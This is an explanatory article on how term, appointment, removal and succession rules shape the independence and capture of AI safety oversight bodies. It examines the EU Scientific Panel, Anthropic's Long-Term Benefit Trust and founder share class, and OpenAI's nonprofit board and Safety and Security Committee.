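# Term limits, appointment and succession rules on AI safety oversight boards and advisory panels

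## What an oversight seat is and how its holder can be captured

AI safety oversight means checking that the organisations building artificial intelligence keep its risks within acceptable bounds. Part of that work falls to small bodies that are, at least formally, separate from the managers they check. Anyone who holds a seat on such a body is an overseer. Some of these bodies belong to the developers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answers to a nonprofit whose board has a safety committee, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust that elects a majority of its directors. Other bodies belong to governments, such as the panel of scientists that advises the European Union on its AI law.

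Every seat has rules about who fills it, how long the holder stays and what happens afterwards. These rules determine whom an overseer has reason to please. A member who needs the chief executive's consent to serve another two years has more reason to please the chief executive than a member whom nobody can dismiss, even if their votes on a model count equally.

### Three kinds of body

Some oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can stop or delay a model's release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair has testified that it formally requested a delay twice. Members of such bodies decide on individual releases, often close to the launch date, so a compromised member can do harm with one vote.

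Other bodies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's nonprofit, choose company directors. OpenAI's nonprofit can also remove them. A trustee who objects to a release usually can't block it and can only help replace the people who approved it. This power is slower than a veto but broader, because directors decide on budgets and chief executives as well as models.

A third group only advises. The EU's Scientific Panel has 60 members, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can warn the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, about systemic risks from general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, requires a simple majority of the members for a formal alert. To get information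 from a developer, the member in charge of the task needs the support of at least a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse the request. An adviser's influence therefore depends on what the recipient does with the advice. A developer may still care a good deal about who sits on the panel, because members can block an alert by denying it a majority.

### Six rules attached to a seat

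The EU panel supplies real examples for most of the rules that any seat needs.

- Appointment: who picks the holder, and from which candidates. The Commission picks the panel's experts after a public call and must choose people independent of AI providers.
- Term and renewal: how long the seat lasts and whether the holder can have it again. The experts serve two years, with renewals possible and no stated cap on their number. (A cap on total service is a term limit.)
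- Removal: who can end the tenure early, and on what grounds. The Commission may dismiss an expert who no longer meets the conditions on independence or confidentiality.
- Vacancy and holdover: what happens when a seat has no new holder. Holdover lets the old member stay on in the meantime, so that someone whose term ended in June may still be voting in December.
- Succession or transfer: whether the holder has any say over who comes next. An EU expert can't delegate the work to anyone else, and the Commission chooses the replacement for a dismissed expert, normally from a reserve list.
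- Limits on work after leaving, often in the form of a cooling-off period. The EU regulation bars experts from compromising jobs and contracts with AI providers "throughout the term of office", and its articles on membership add no waiting period after that.

A missing successor is also a practical problem. OpenAI's nonprofit had one year from the October 2025 restructuring to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026, Not For Private Gain could still find only one such director.

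The effect of each rule also depends on the others. A five-year term gives its holder little protection if the appointing authority can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. A term limit does little to limit time in office if members can stay on indefinitely after their terms expire.

### What capture means

An overseer is captured when they regularly serve the interests of the organisation they oversee instead of the public purpose of their seat. The idea comes from the study of government regulators, where some definitions are broader than others. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes a broad one from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, even a company that persuades a regulator to adopt a good rule has captured the regulator.

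*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets two narrower conditions for capture: the outcome must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have produced it. These conditions exclude bad decisions that officials reach on their own and lobbying that fails. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition that adds repetition, in which agencies "consistently adopt" the policies that regulated companies favour. Repetition seems essential for judging a single overseer, because a safety committee that approves one release may simply have reviewed a safe model.

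The public interest is the harder condition to apply. When Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 distinct goals. The condition is somewhat easier to apply to a safety seat whose charter states a narrow purpose, though people can still disagree about whether a given release served that purpose.

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of why capture happens in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under and that it works mainly for their benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.) Industries seek regulation because the state can keep competitors out or fix prices. A small industry with much to gain will spend money and effort to get a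 rule, while millions of consumers who each lose a little have too little at stake to learn about it.

Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from the railways mainly on short hauls, so he expected railways to fight hardest for low limits where rail hauls were short. As he expected, states with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, as did states with more farm trucks and better roads. Together, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, gave weaker results, which Stigler himself called not robust. A reassessment in the online magazine ProMarket half a century later uses his claim about industries acquiring regulation as its main example of overclaiming.

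Neither test looks at an individual regulator making a decision, but Stigler's conclusion does apply to individual seats. Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railways and trucking, for favouring the railways, and he thought the criticism was useless. To get a different commission, reformers would have to change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". The rules of a seat are one way to change how its holder is rewarded.

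### Five channels of capture

Capture can begin with the selection of a friendly member. A company doesn't need to change anyone's mind if the person who gets the seat already agrees with it. Stigler described industries that lose a favour and then work to elect "a more complaisant successor". In AI, one interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry supports people whose sincere convictions match its own, and Wei and colleagues cite invitations to advisory boards as one way of promoting such people. This is difficult to police. The EU panel's declarations of interest should reveal a consulting contract or a spouse's job, but an expert doesn't have to declare a sincere belief that most AI risks are overblown.

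An overseer who hopes to be reappointed has a reason to please whoever grants the next term. Whether this leads to capture depends on who that is. An EU expert who wants a second term has to stay on good terms with the Commission, and an AI developer could exploit this only by influencing the Commission first. If a developer's own chief executive decides on renewals, the developer can pressure the overseer directly. Fear of dismissal creates the same incentive, but dismissal can come before the term ends.

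The hope of a later job can influence an overseer even if no one makes an offer. It's enough for a company to hire former overseers who were easy to work with and for current ones to notice. Stigler conjectured that legislators take much of their reward in such respectable forms. He wrote that a company can send legal work to a congressman's law firm, but would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician. An AI researcher on an oversight panel is probably closer to the lawyer, since developers routinely pay for research and advice.

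There is little evidence on this channel in AI. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American policy experts and none with current employees of the companies that develop general-purpose models. Some interviewees saw no major issue yet with the revolving door between government and industry, while others expected one as soon as there were rules to enforce. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry. Birhane and colleagues later found revolving-door cases in 10 of 100 news articles. Six came from the 25 articles that experts had collected for their relevance, and four from the 75 found by a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The counts depend heavily on how the articles are chosen, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

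Even an honest overseer with no ambitions can depend on the overseen organisation for information, and a one-sided briefing will tend to lead it to management's conclusion. The developer usually runs the tests, keeps the logs and decides what goes into the briefing. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how officials who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it. Those companies have a stake in the answer. In nine of the 17 interviews, experts told Wei and colleagues that AI companies control or withhold information to shape policy. The trade publication The Decoder reported that senior management at OpenAI briefs the safety committee on its evaluations of major models.

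Shared outlook is the hardest channel to pin down. The legal scholar James Kwak called it "cultural capture" and traced it to people's tendency to side with those they see as their own group, those of higher status, and those they know socially. According to ProMarket, he argued that banks had won regulators over before the 2008 financial crisis partly by convincing them that deregulation served the public. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that cultural capture can lead to the same outcomes as ordinary capture without any corruption, and that he had trouble telling it apart from ideology. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that it is hard to prove. The evidence for it in AI is mixed. Seven of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about the status of company executives and engineers, but none suggested that regulators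 had come to identify with the industry.

Most of these interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy as of early 2024. At that point no one was enforcing rules on general-purpose models in the United States or the EU, and the questions concerned legislators and agencies far more than company boards. The interviews are better evidence that the channels exist than of how strong they are now.

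Rules on appointment, renewal, removal and work after leaving the board or panel can reduce capture through the selection and reward of members. They do much less to prevent capture through skewed briefings or shared friends.

### When a seat works as a personal asset

Capture concerns whom the overseer serves. Whether the seat has turned into something like the holder's own property is a separate matter. The owner of a house can stay in it, rent it out, leave it to a daughter and refuse to let anyone put her out. An oversight seat works as a personal asset to the extent that its holder has the matching powers:

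1. Can the holder keep it at will? Yes, if there is no end date, or if the holder can renew the term or hold over without anyone else's consent.
2. Can the holder profit from it? Yes, if the rules let the holder draw private gain from the position beyond a fixed payment for the work, for instance through contracts with the overseen organisation or a job there afterwards.
3. Can the holder choose who gets it next? Yes, if the holder names the successor or has the deciding vote.
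4. Can the holder hold it against removal? Yes, if nobody else can end the tenure, even for serious neglect.

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the seat is fully a personal asset and fails the test. If only some answers are yes, it is an asset only in those respects. The answers depend on the rules, not on how the current holder behaves, and many are partial. For example, an EU expert can't keep the seat at will or pick a successor, but has some protection against removal, because the European Commission's regulation ties dismissal to stated conditions. The expert also has some room to profit later, because the regulation sets no cooling-off period.

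Two hypothetical panels illustrate the test. Each has five seats, and three votes on either panel can delay a developer's new model by 90 days.

| Rule | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The developer's founders picked the first five members | A parliamentary committee picks every member after an open call |
| Term and renewal | No end date | One five-year term without renewal; one seat comes up each year |
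| Removal | Nobody can remove a member | The committee can remove a member at any time |
| Vacancy and holdover | The member stays until a successor is ready | The member leaves on the last day, even if the seat then stands empty |
| Succession | The departing member names the successor | The departing member has no say |
| Outside and later work | No limits | Fixed salary; no work for the developer during the term or for two years after it |

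The answer to all four questions is yes for Panel A and no for Panel B, except that a job with the developer after a two-year wait might still be worth something to a Panel B member.

Suppose a retired engineer sits on Panel A for nineteen years. She turns down every consulting contract, votes to delay four models that needed more testing, and names a successor who is stricter than she was. The developer has not captured her, but her seat still fails the test, because the rules would have let her take the contracts and give the seat to a friend at the company. If her judgement had faded in year fifteen, no one could have replaced her. Because members name their own successors, the founders' original picks also continue to influence who sits on the panel after the founders are gone.

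Panel B's members own nothing, but the developer has more chances to influence appointments. Over fifteen years the committee fills fifteen seats as terms run out, and each time the developer can promote a sympathetic candidate. The removal rule cancels the protection that staggered terms should provide. If the committee had to wait for terms to end, replacing a majority would take three vacancies, with at least two years between the first and the third. But if the developer wins over the committee, the committee can dismiss the member who asks the hardest questions, and the other four will see that they could be dismissed for doing the same.

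The developer may not need the committee. Suppose Panel B has no staff, the developer runs all the tests and writes the briefing, and most members have spent their careers among its researchers. They draw their salaries, keep every rule and plan to leave on time. For three years they approve each model based on test results that an outside laboratory would have questioned. None of them treats the seat as property or has taken a favour, yet the panel regularly serves the developer's interests.

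## The case for trustees who choose their own successors

The sitting members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) choose its new members, as do those of the hypothetical Panel A. Such a body is self-perpetuating. This seems an odd way to supervise a company, because nobody outside the group has to approve new members. The argument for it begins with the company's directors and the people they have to please.

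### Why directors might need different voters

In an ordinary American company, stockholders elect the directors, and only stockholders can remove or sue them. Companies also often pay directors in stock. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it concluded from these facts that the key accountability mechanisms in corporate law all push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first.

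Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic didn't think this status was enough, because a PBC's directors may lawfully hold back a model that could hurt outsiders but still face re-election by stockholders who lost money on the delay.

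An AI company can harm people who have no contract with it, such as the residents of a town that loses its water supply to an AI-assisted cyberattack. Unlike customers, workers and suppliers, they had no chance to bargain with the company over prices and terms. Economists call such harms externalities. Anthropic argued that AI may produce them on an unprecedented scale, including threats to humanity as a whole, and that laws have yet to catch up. If outsiders can't bargain and the law doesn't yet protect them, someone with power over the directors should have a reason to consider their interests. Anthropic therefore let people with no financial stake in the company elect some of its directors.

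Morley, Berger and Simmerman make much the same case in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They designed and drafted the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they are reliable on what the rules were meant to do but aren't neutral judges of whether the rules work. They compare the trustees' choice of successors to the way directors of a hospital or another commercial nonprofit choose theirs. The comparison is limited because a nonprofit hospital has no stockholders hoping for a profit.

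Self-selection looks most attractive when compared with the alternatives inside a company. If stockholders picked the trustees, the trustees would depend on the same people as ordinary directors do, and a separate body would achieve little. If the chief executive picked them, the chief executive would be choosing their own overseers. Trustees who elect each other avoid both problems. The arrangement also fits Stigler's advice that regulators' rewards shouldn't depend on the industry they regulate.

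Trustees without shares have one less motive to favour profit, because they gain nothing from a hasty release. But holding no shares doesn't give them a motive to be vigilant, because they lose nothing by ignoring such a release. Much therefore depends on the character of the first five trustees and on how seriously they judge one another.

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and was not yet ready to recommend it to others. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and leave day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy alone. One of its examples was making sure leaders have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks, even if that means launching after a competitor.

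### The 2023 design

The idea is older than the Trust. Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents in 2021 and reworked the legal structure before the committee was due to elect its first director in 2023. The version that Anthropic and its lawyers then described had six parts:

1. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included the heads of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and of the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
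2. Each trustee serves a one-year term.
3. The trustees elect their successors by a vote among themselves. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views.
4. The Trust holds a special kind of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. Its financial value is very small.
5. The number of directors rises in stages, from one of five to two and then three, as time passes or the company raises more money.
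6. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent (an override). The required majority grows over time.

Anthropic said it chose the phase-in so that it could correct mistakes in an untested structure, and because it believed that young companies work best with simple governance and few stakeholders.

The blog ailabwatch reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the company's charter gave the Trust the right to elect a second director in July 2024 and a third that November. A comment under a reposted copy of the piece quotes the clause that set the November date. The final stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition triggered it two and a half years before the fixed date. However, the Trust may not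 fill a seat as soon as it gains the right to do so. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but its choice of Jay Kreps was not announced until May 2024.

The Trust's legal form affects who can hold the trustees to their duties. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse their powers. The Trust is a "purpose trust", which has no beneficiaries, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust Agreement, which contains the Trust's internal rules, gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough.

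ailabwatch at first saw this as an easy way for Anthropic to subvert the Trust. In the comments under *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, the post's author later passed on an assurance that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the Trust breaks the rules, but added that he hadn't verified it. Even on that reading, enforcement is lopsided. An overly strict trustee costs the company and its stockholders money, and they can go to court if they think the trustee has broken the rules. An overly lax trustee mainly endangers people outside the company, and the lawyers' account mentions no right for them to sue.

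The trustees also depend on Anthropic for information. They may request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, but the company may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees also receive advance notice of some major decisions. For example, Anthropic had to give them five calendar days' notice before it sold or transferred stock carrying half or more of the votes. ailabwatch would have preferred a threshold of 2%, but said it did not know how burdensome such a rule would be.

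### The debate over one-year terms

Morley and colleagues say the terms are short so that trustees' peers re-evaluate them often. An early reader of the announcement worried that an annual search for successors could take up a huge share of the trustees' time, since none of them works full-time for the Trust, and that the Trust might lose its institutional memory if all five terms ended together. The reader asked whether Anthropic had considered staggering the terms. The reply, attributed to a member of Anthropic's staff, was that one year is typical for board-style positions, that members often stay much longer because their colleagues can re-elect them, and that the matter was now up to the trustees.

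This answers both worries reasonably well. If the trustees usually renew each other, they have no annual search to run and lose little institutional memory. But the one-year term then does little to limit time in office. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers mention a cap on the number of terms, so a trustee could presumably be renewed every year for twenty years.

Trustees who need their colleagues' votes to be renewed depend on those colleagues. Suppose the trustees decide by simple majority, and three of the five want to avoid friction with the company. Even without a power of dismissal, they can remove the two who keep asking for test results by waiting until the year is over and electing two other people. Staggering the terms would preserve the Trust's institutional memory but wouldn't solve this problem, because with one-year terms every trustee would still face a vote within twelve months.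 A longer term would give a dissenter more time before that vote.

The company has no vote in these elections, but the trustees must consider the chief executive's views on appointments. If that duty also covers renewals, the chief executive can comment on every trustee every year.

The trustees have used their power to choose colleagues. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as its newest member.

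### Share classes since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after an offering at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The prospectus, which described the company to investors before the sale, sets out five classes of stock. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and the newsletter thezvi explain these classes.

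| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Generally none, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including elections for seats outside the Trust's control | None |
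| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with generally no other vote | None |

The board now has seven seats. The Trust's single Class T share elects four directors, and the founders' single Class F share can decide who fills the other three seats. The Trust therefore has a majority of one, and it loses a vote if any of its four directors sides with the other three. It also can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

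The rule against financial interests covers the trustees but not the directors, who can still own stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who is Anthropic's lead independent director, has 9,410 shares as stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up had also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. In 2023, Anthropic itself listed payment in stock among the things that align directors with stockholders, and the Trust does not remove that incentive.

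Anthropic created the Trust to make its directors more independent, but the Trust's power also exempts the company from some Nasdaq requirements, including an independent committee for nominations and governance. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominations and governance committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard from October 2026. She is also a co-founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

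### The founders' 50.1%

The founders' Class F share carries the same proportion of the total vote however many other shares exist. If Class A holders have 1,000 votes, the Class F share has about 1,004. If Anthropic issues new stock that raises the Class A total to 2,000, the Class F share has about 2,008. The founders' votes also don't depend on how large an economic stake they keep, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays CNBC's reporting.

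Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC and a majority normally decides how it votes, so any four founders can control the outcome but the chief executive can't do so alone. If no position wins a majority, the founders' share generally follows the split among Class A voters, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus.

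Anthropic's justification is that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This differs from the argument for the Trust in 2023, when the company wanted some directors to answer to people with no money at stake. The founders have a great deal of money at stake, and the claim is that their convictions will outweigh it.

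Libnanews gives the most detailed description of how the founders' control ends. Subject to conditions in the prospectus, a transition starts once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, or about a year and a half after the number drops to two, Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Dissolving Founder LLC is one of the other events that can end the arrangement. Four founders could leave without triggering the transition, and two of the remaining three could then direct 50.1% of the votes by majority vote. thezvi expects the founders' control to end well after Anthropic anticipates a "singularity", a runaway advance in AI. If so, the founders will still hold their share during the period for which Anthropic built the Trust.

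The Standard reports that the board will then split into three groups of similar size, each with three-year terms. Companies once used such staggered boards widely to slow hostile takeovers. With seven directors, only two or three seats would come up each year, so a new owner who won every vote would need two annual elections to replace a majority. This protection would matter most if the Trust's share had disappeared as well, because ordinary stockholders can't replace a majority while the Trust still elects four directors.

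The Trust's rights can outlast the founders'. According to Libnanews, if the Class T share still exists when Class F ends, the Trust keeps its seats and Class A holders decide the rest. ailabwatch read the earlier charter to mean that the Class T stock would last forever unless the Trust chose to convert it, but he found this so surprising that he doubted his reading.

The prospectus also covers what happens if someone not bound by Anthropic's mission ends up holding Class T. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. By Anthropic's own reasoning, this is weak protection. The company created the Trust because it thought a legal purpose was not enough when directors answer to people with other interests, and the new holder of Class T would elect most of the board.

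These accounts of the prospectus cover directors and stockholders. The two 2023 descriptions remain the most detailed guide to the trustees' own terms, and neither mentions a way to dismiss a trustee before the one-year term ends. A lawsuit to enforce the Trust might lead to a trustee's dismissal, since courts can generally remove trustees for serious breaches of duty.

### Who can override the Trust

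The figure usually given for an override, 85% of the votes, comes from the charter that applied before the listing. It was one of two majorities, either of which was enough, and the Trust's own stock didn't count. ailabwatch quotes the clause in full.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By type of stock (all three required) | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
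| By total votes | 75% | 85% |

(Preferred stock is the kind that investors in private companies usually receive, and Series A was an early round of investment.)

The first route could succeed with far fewer than 85% of the votes. Suppose that out of 100 votes the founders had 30, Series A investors 10, other preferred investors 50 and everyone else 10. An override would have needed 22.5 votes from the founders, 5 from Series A and 37.5 from the other preferred investors, or 65 in total. This route also depended on the founders, who could block it with more than a quarter of their stock.

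Anthropic wrote that the required majorities would increase as the Trust's power phased in. In the charter, they increased once, a year after the phase-in was complete. ailabwatch said Anthropic's description would be odd and misleading if it referred to this clause, but suggested it might refer to the unpublished Trust Agreement instead.

The old charter also required 75% of the board to approve any amendment to the parts that protect the Trust, which makes a hostile override look much harder. On a board of five that meant four directors, so at least two of the Trust's three had to agree. If the same rule applied to the present board of seven, it would take six directors, including at least three of the Trust's four. The Trust could try to replace its directors before they voted. ailabwatch thought this gave the Trust a lot of protection against changes to the charter, though not necessarily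 against changes to the Trust Agreement.

The listing may have changed or removed one or both thresholds. Preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company goes public, so Anthropic probably had to rewrite at least the route that counted preferred stock separately. Libnanews writes that the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment, but gives no number.

Suppose, however, that the 85% test carried over and counted the founders' share like any other. Financial Express puts each founder's personal stock at 1.6% of the total vote, or 11.2% for all seven. With the 50.1% from Class F, they would have 61.3%. Nobody could override the Trust without the founders, but they would need another 23.7 points, or about three-fifths of the votes held by everyone else, to override it themselves.

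thezvi goes further and lists among his main conclusions from the prospectus that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the Trust. The share classes suggest how this might work. Class E gives employees votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares that they have pledged to charity. If changes to the Trust are among those matters, employees' votes could close the gap without any support from outside investors. That would make the claim plausible, but it is one commentator's reading, and the amendment clause in the charter adopted for the listing would have to confirm it.

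This clause matters because the seven founders include the chief executive, the president, the chief science officer and the head of interpretability research (the study of how models work internally). If thezvi is right, the people whom the Trust is supposed to check could end its powers with the help of their own staff. The Trust would then be well insulated from outside investors but much less so from management. There is also a dispute over whether an override holds trustees accountable or makes them powerless, and the answer must depend partly on who can use it.

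### The asset test

The four questions about personal assets give quite different results for a trustee's seat and for the founders' share.

| Can the holder... | A trustee's seat | The founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| keep it at will? | One trustee can't, but all five can keep renewing each other | Mostly yes, as long as at least three eligible founders remain |
| profit from it? | Only a little during the term | Not directly |
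| choose who gets it next? | Only with other trustees, after consulting the company | Apparently not |
| hold it against removal? | Partly | Yes, against public stockholders |

Individual trustees have little financial stake in Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reports that they are paid only for their time and service and that none of them has equity in the company. The 2023 descriptions mention no waiting period before a trustee can take a job there, so a trustee could still profit later. Each trustee's position also depends on the votes of the others.

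The five trustees together come much closer to owning their seats. They can stay as long as they agree among themselves, they fill every vacancy, and only an override or a lawsuit can force them out. Like Panel A's founders, Anthropic's board picked the first members. It has less control over later choices, because a new trustee needs the votes of the remaining trustees. This also means a departing trustee can't simply hand the seat to a friend.

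The founders' share has no resale value because it pays no dividends and Anthropic will eventually take it back for nothing. It is still an asset because it protects the founders' other interests in the company. Together they own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and most of them hold senior jobs there. Each sold about $280 million of stock in the offering without weakening the Class F vote.

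It isn't clear that the founders can leave this control to anyone. The Straits Times describes them as the initial members of Founder LLC, so others might be able to join, but the published rules for when it ends count only eligible founders. The Trust's share has no comparable end date. Once the founders have gone, five trustees who choose their own successors will control the largest bloc of seats on Anthropic's board.

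## The case for supervision by public officials

Only Anthropic and some of its stockholders appear to have the right to sue the company's trustees for neglecting their duties. Supporters of public supervision want a state official to have that right. They argue that overseers stay independent only if someone with no stake in the company can enforce the rules that govern their seats. OpenAI comes closest to this model, and supporters base much of their argument on its history.

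### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. The six directors included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

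Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and nobody outvoted them or amended the charter. They lost because the staff could leave for Microsoft and no outside authority had a duty to intervene on the board's behalf. Supporters of public supervision can fairly conclude that the right to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if directors lose their seats for exercising it.

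The directors explained themselves poorly, though, and a revolt by almost the entire staff is also a kind of accountability. An attorney general who investigated the dispute might have sided with Altman. But no independent body examined it before directors were replaced.

### A committee that the board could remake

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and made Altman a member, so he helped oversee the safety decisions of the company he ran. In September 2024 the board reorganized the committee without him, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

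This made the committee more independent of management. But within four months the board had created the committee, appointed its members and changed its membership without needing anyone's consent, and it could have reappointed Altman the same way. The committee's powers came from a board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. According to Delaware News, this means Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents "all of humanity" in dealings with OpenAI. She can therefore act for outsiders who would have no say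 in an ordinary company.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), this would have left the nonprofit with no more power than a minority shareholder. If the new company had grossly disregarded the mission, only shareholders could have acted.

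Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and that October the two officials allowed the restructuring to go ahead in return for 20 commitments. This is probably the best evidence that public supervision works. The officials obtained protections the company had not offered, on behalf of people who couldn't have negotiated for themselves. They may not deserve all the credit, since Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI over the restructuring then.

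According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a special class of stock, Class N, gives the nonprofit the right to appoint and remove the PBC's directors for as long as the nonprofit holds it. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or, with narrow exceptions, to create new stock with voting rights over directors.

The nonprofit can remove a director of the PBC, and so can two-thirds of the PBC's shareholders, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Only the nonprofit can choose the replacements.

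On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) may consider only the mission, not what a delay would cost shareholders. On everything else, they have a PBC board's usual freedom to decide how to weigh the public's interests against the shareholders', as The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* explains. Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue. Moving a launch forward by a month could be a matter of safety or of product strategy, and as of September 2026 OpenAI had not published how it distinguishes the two.

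The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The agreement also provides for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send that contract to Bonta's office but does not have to publish it.

The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the PBC's. The chair can still observe every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the information the PBC's directors regularly receive. This gives the chair some protection against one-sided briefings, although the directors may depend on management for their information.

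According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI found the required second director from outside the PBC's board, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, about six weeks before the deadline. That left nine of the eleven directors also sitting on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise.

The agreement requires these nine to take annual training on their duties to each board. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside counsel give the training, so an officer of the company helps teach its overseers what those duties are.

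### No rules on the committee's own seats

None of the California agreement's 28 numbered paragraphs sets a term for SSC members, limits their reappointment, gives grounds for removing them or sets a deadline for replacing them. The agreement also doesn't require a waiting period before a former member can work for the PBC. It names Kolter as the first chair but doesn't guarantee him any length of service. The list of commitments that Jennings published has the same gaps.

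The nonprofit's internal rules may cover some of this. But the agreement doesn't require the nonprofit to warn Bonta's office about a change unless the change materially affects the committee's authority.

This leaves a way around the protections. If the SSC delayed a profitable model, the nonprofit's board could replace two of the committee's members a month later. Because the committee's authority would not change, the board would apparently not have to notify the attorney general. It could also replace the committee's chair with another director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Nine of the eleven people making these decisions would be directors of the company whose model the committee had delayed.

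An attorney general could still go to court. The nonprofit's directors owe a legal duty to its mission, and removing a member to speed up a launch would probably breach that duty. But the state would have to prove the directors' motive, and they could say they wanted someone with more expertise in cybersecurity. A rule that allowed removal only for serious misconduct, after notice to the attorney general, would make the case much easier to bring.

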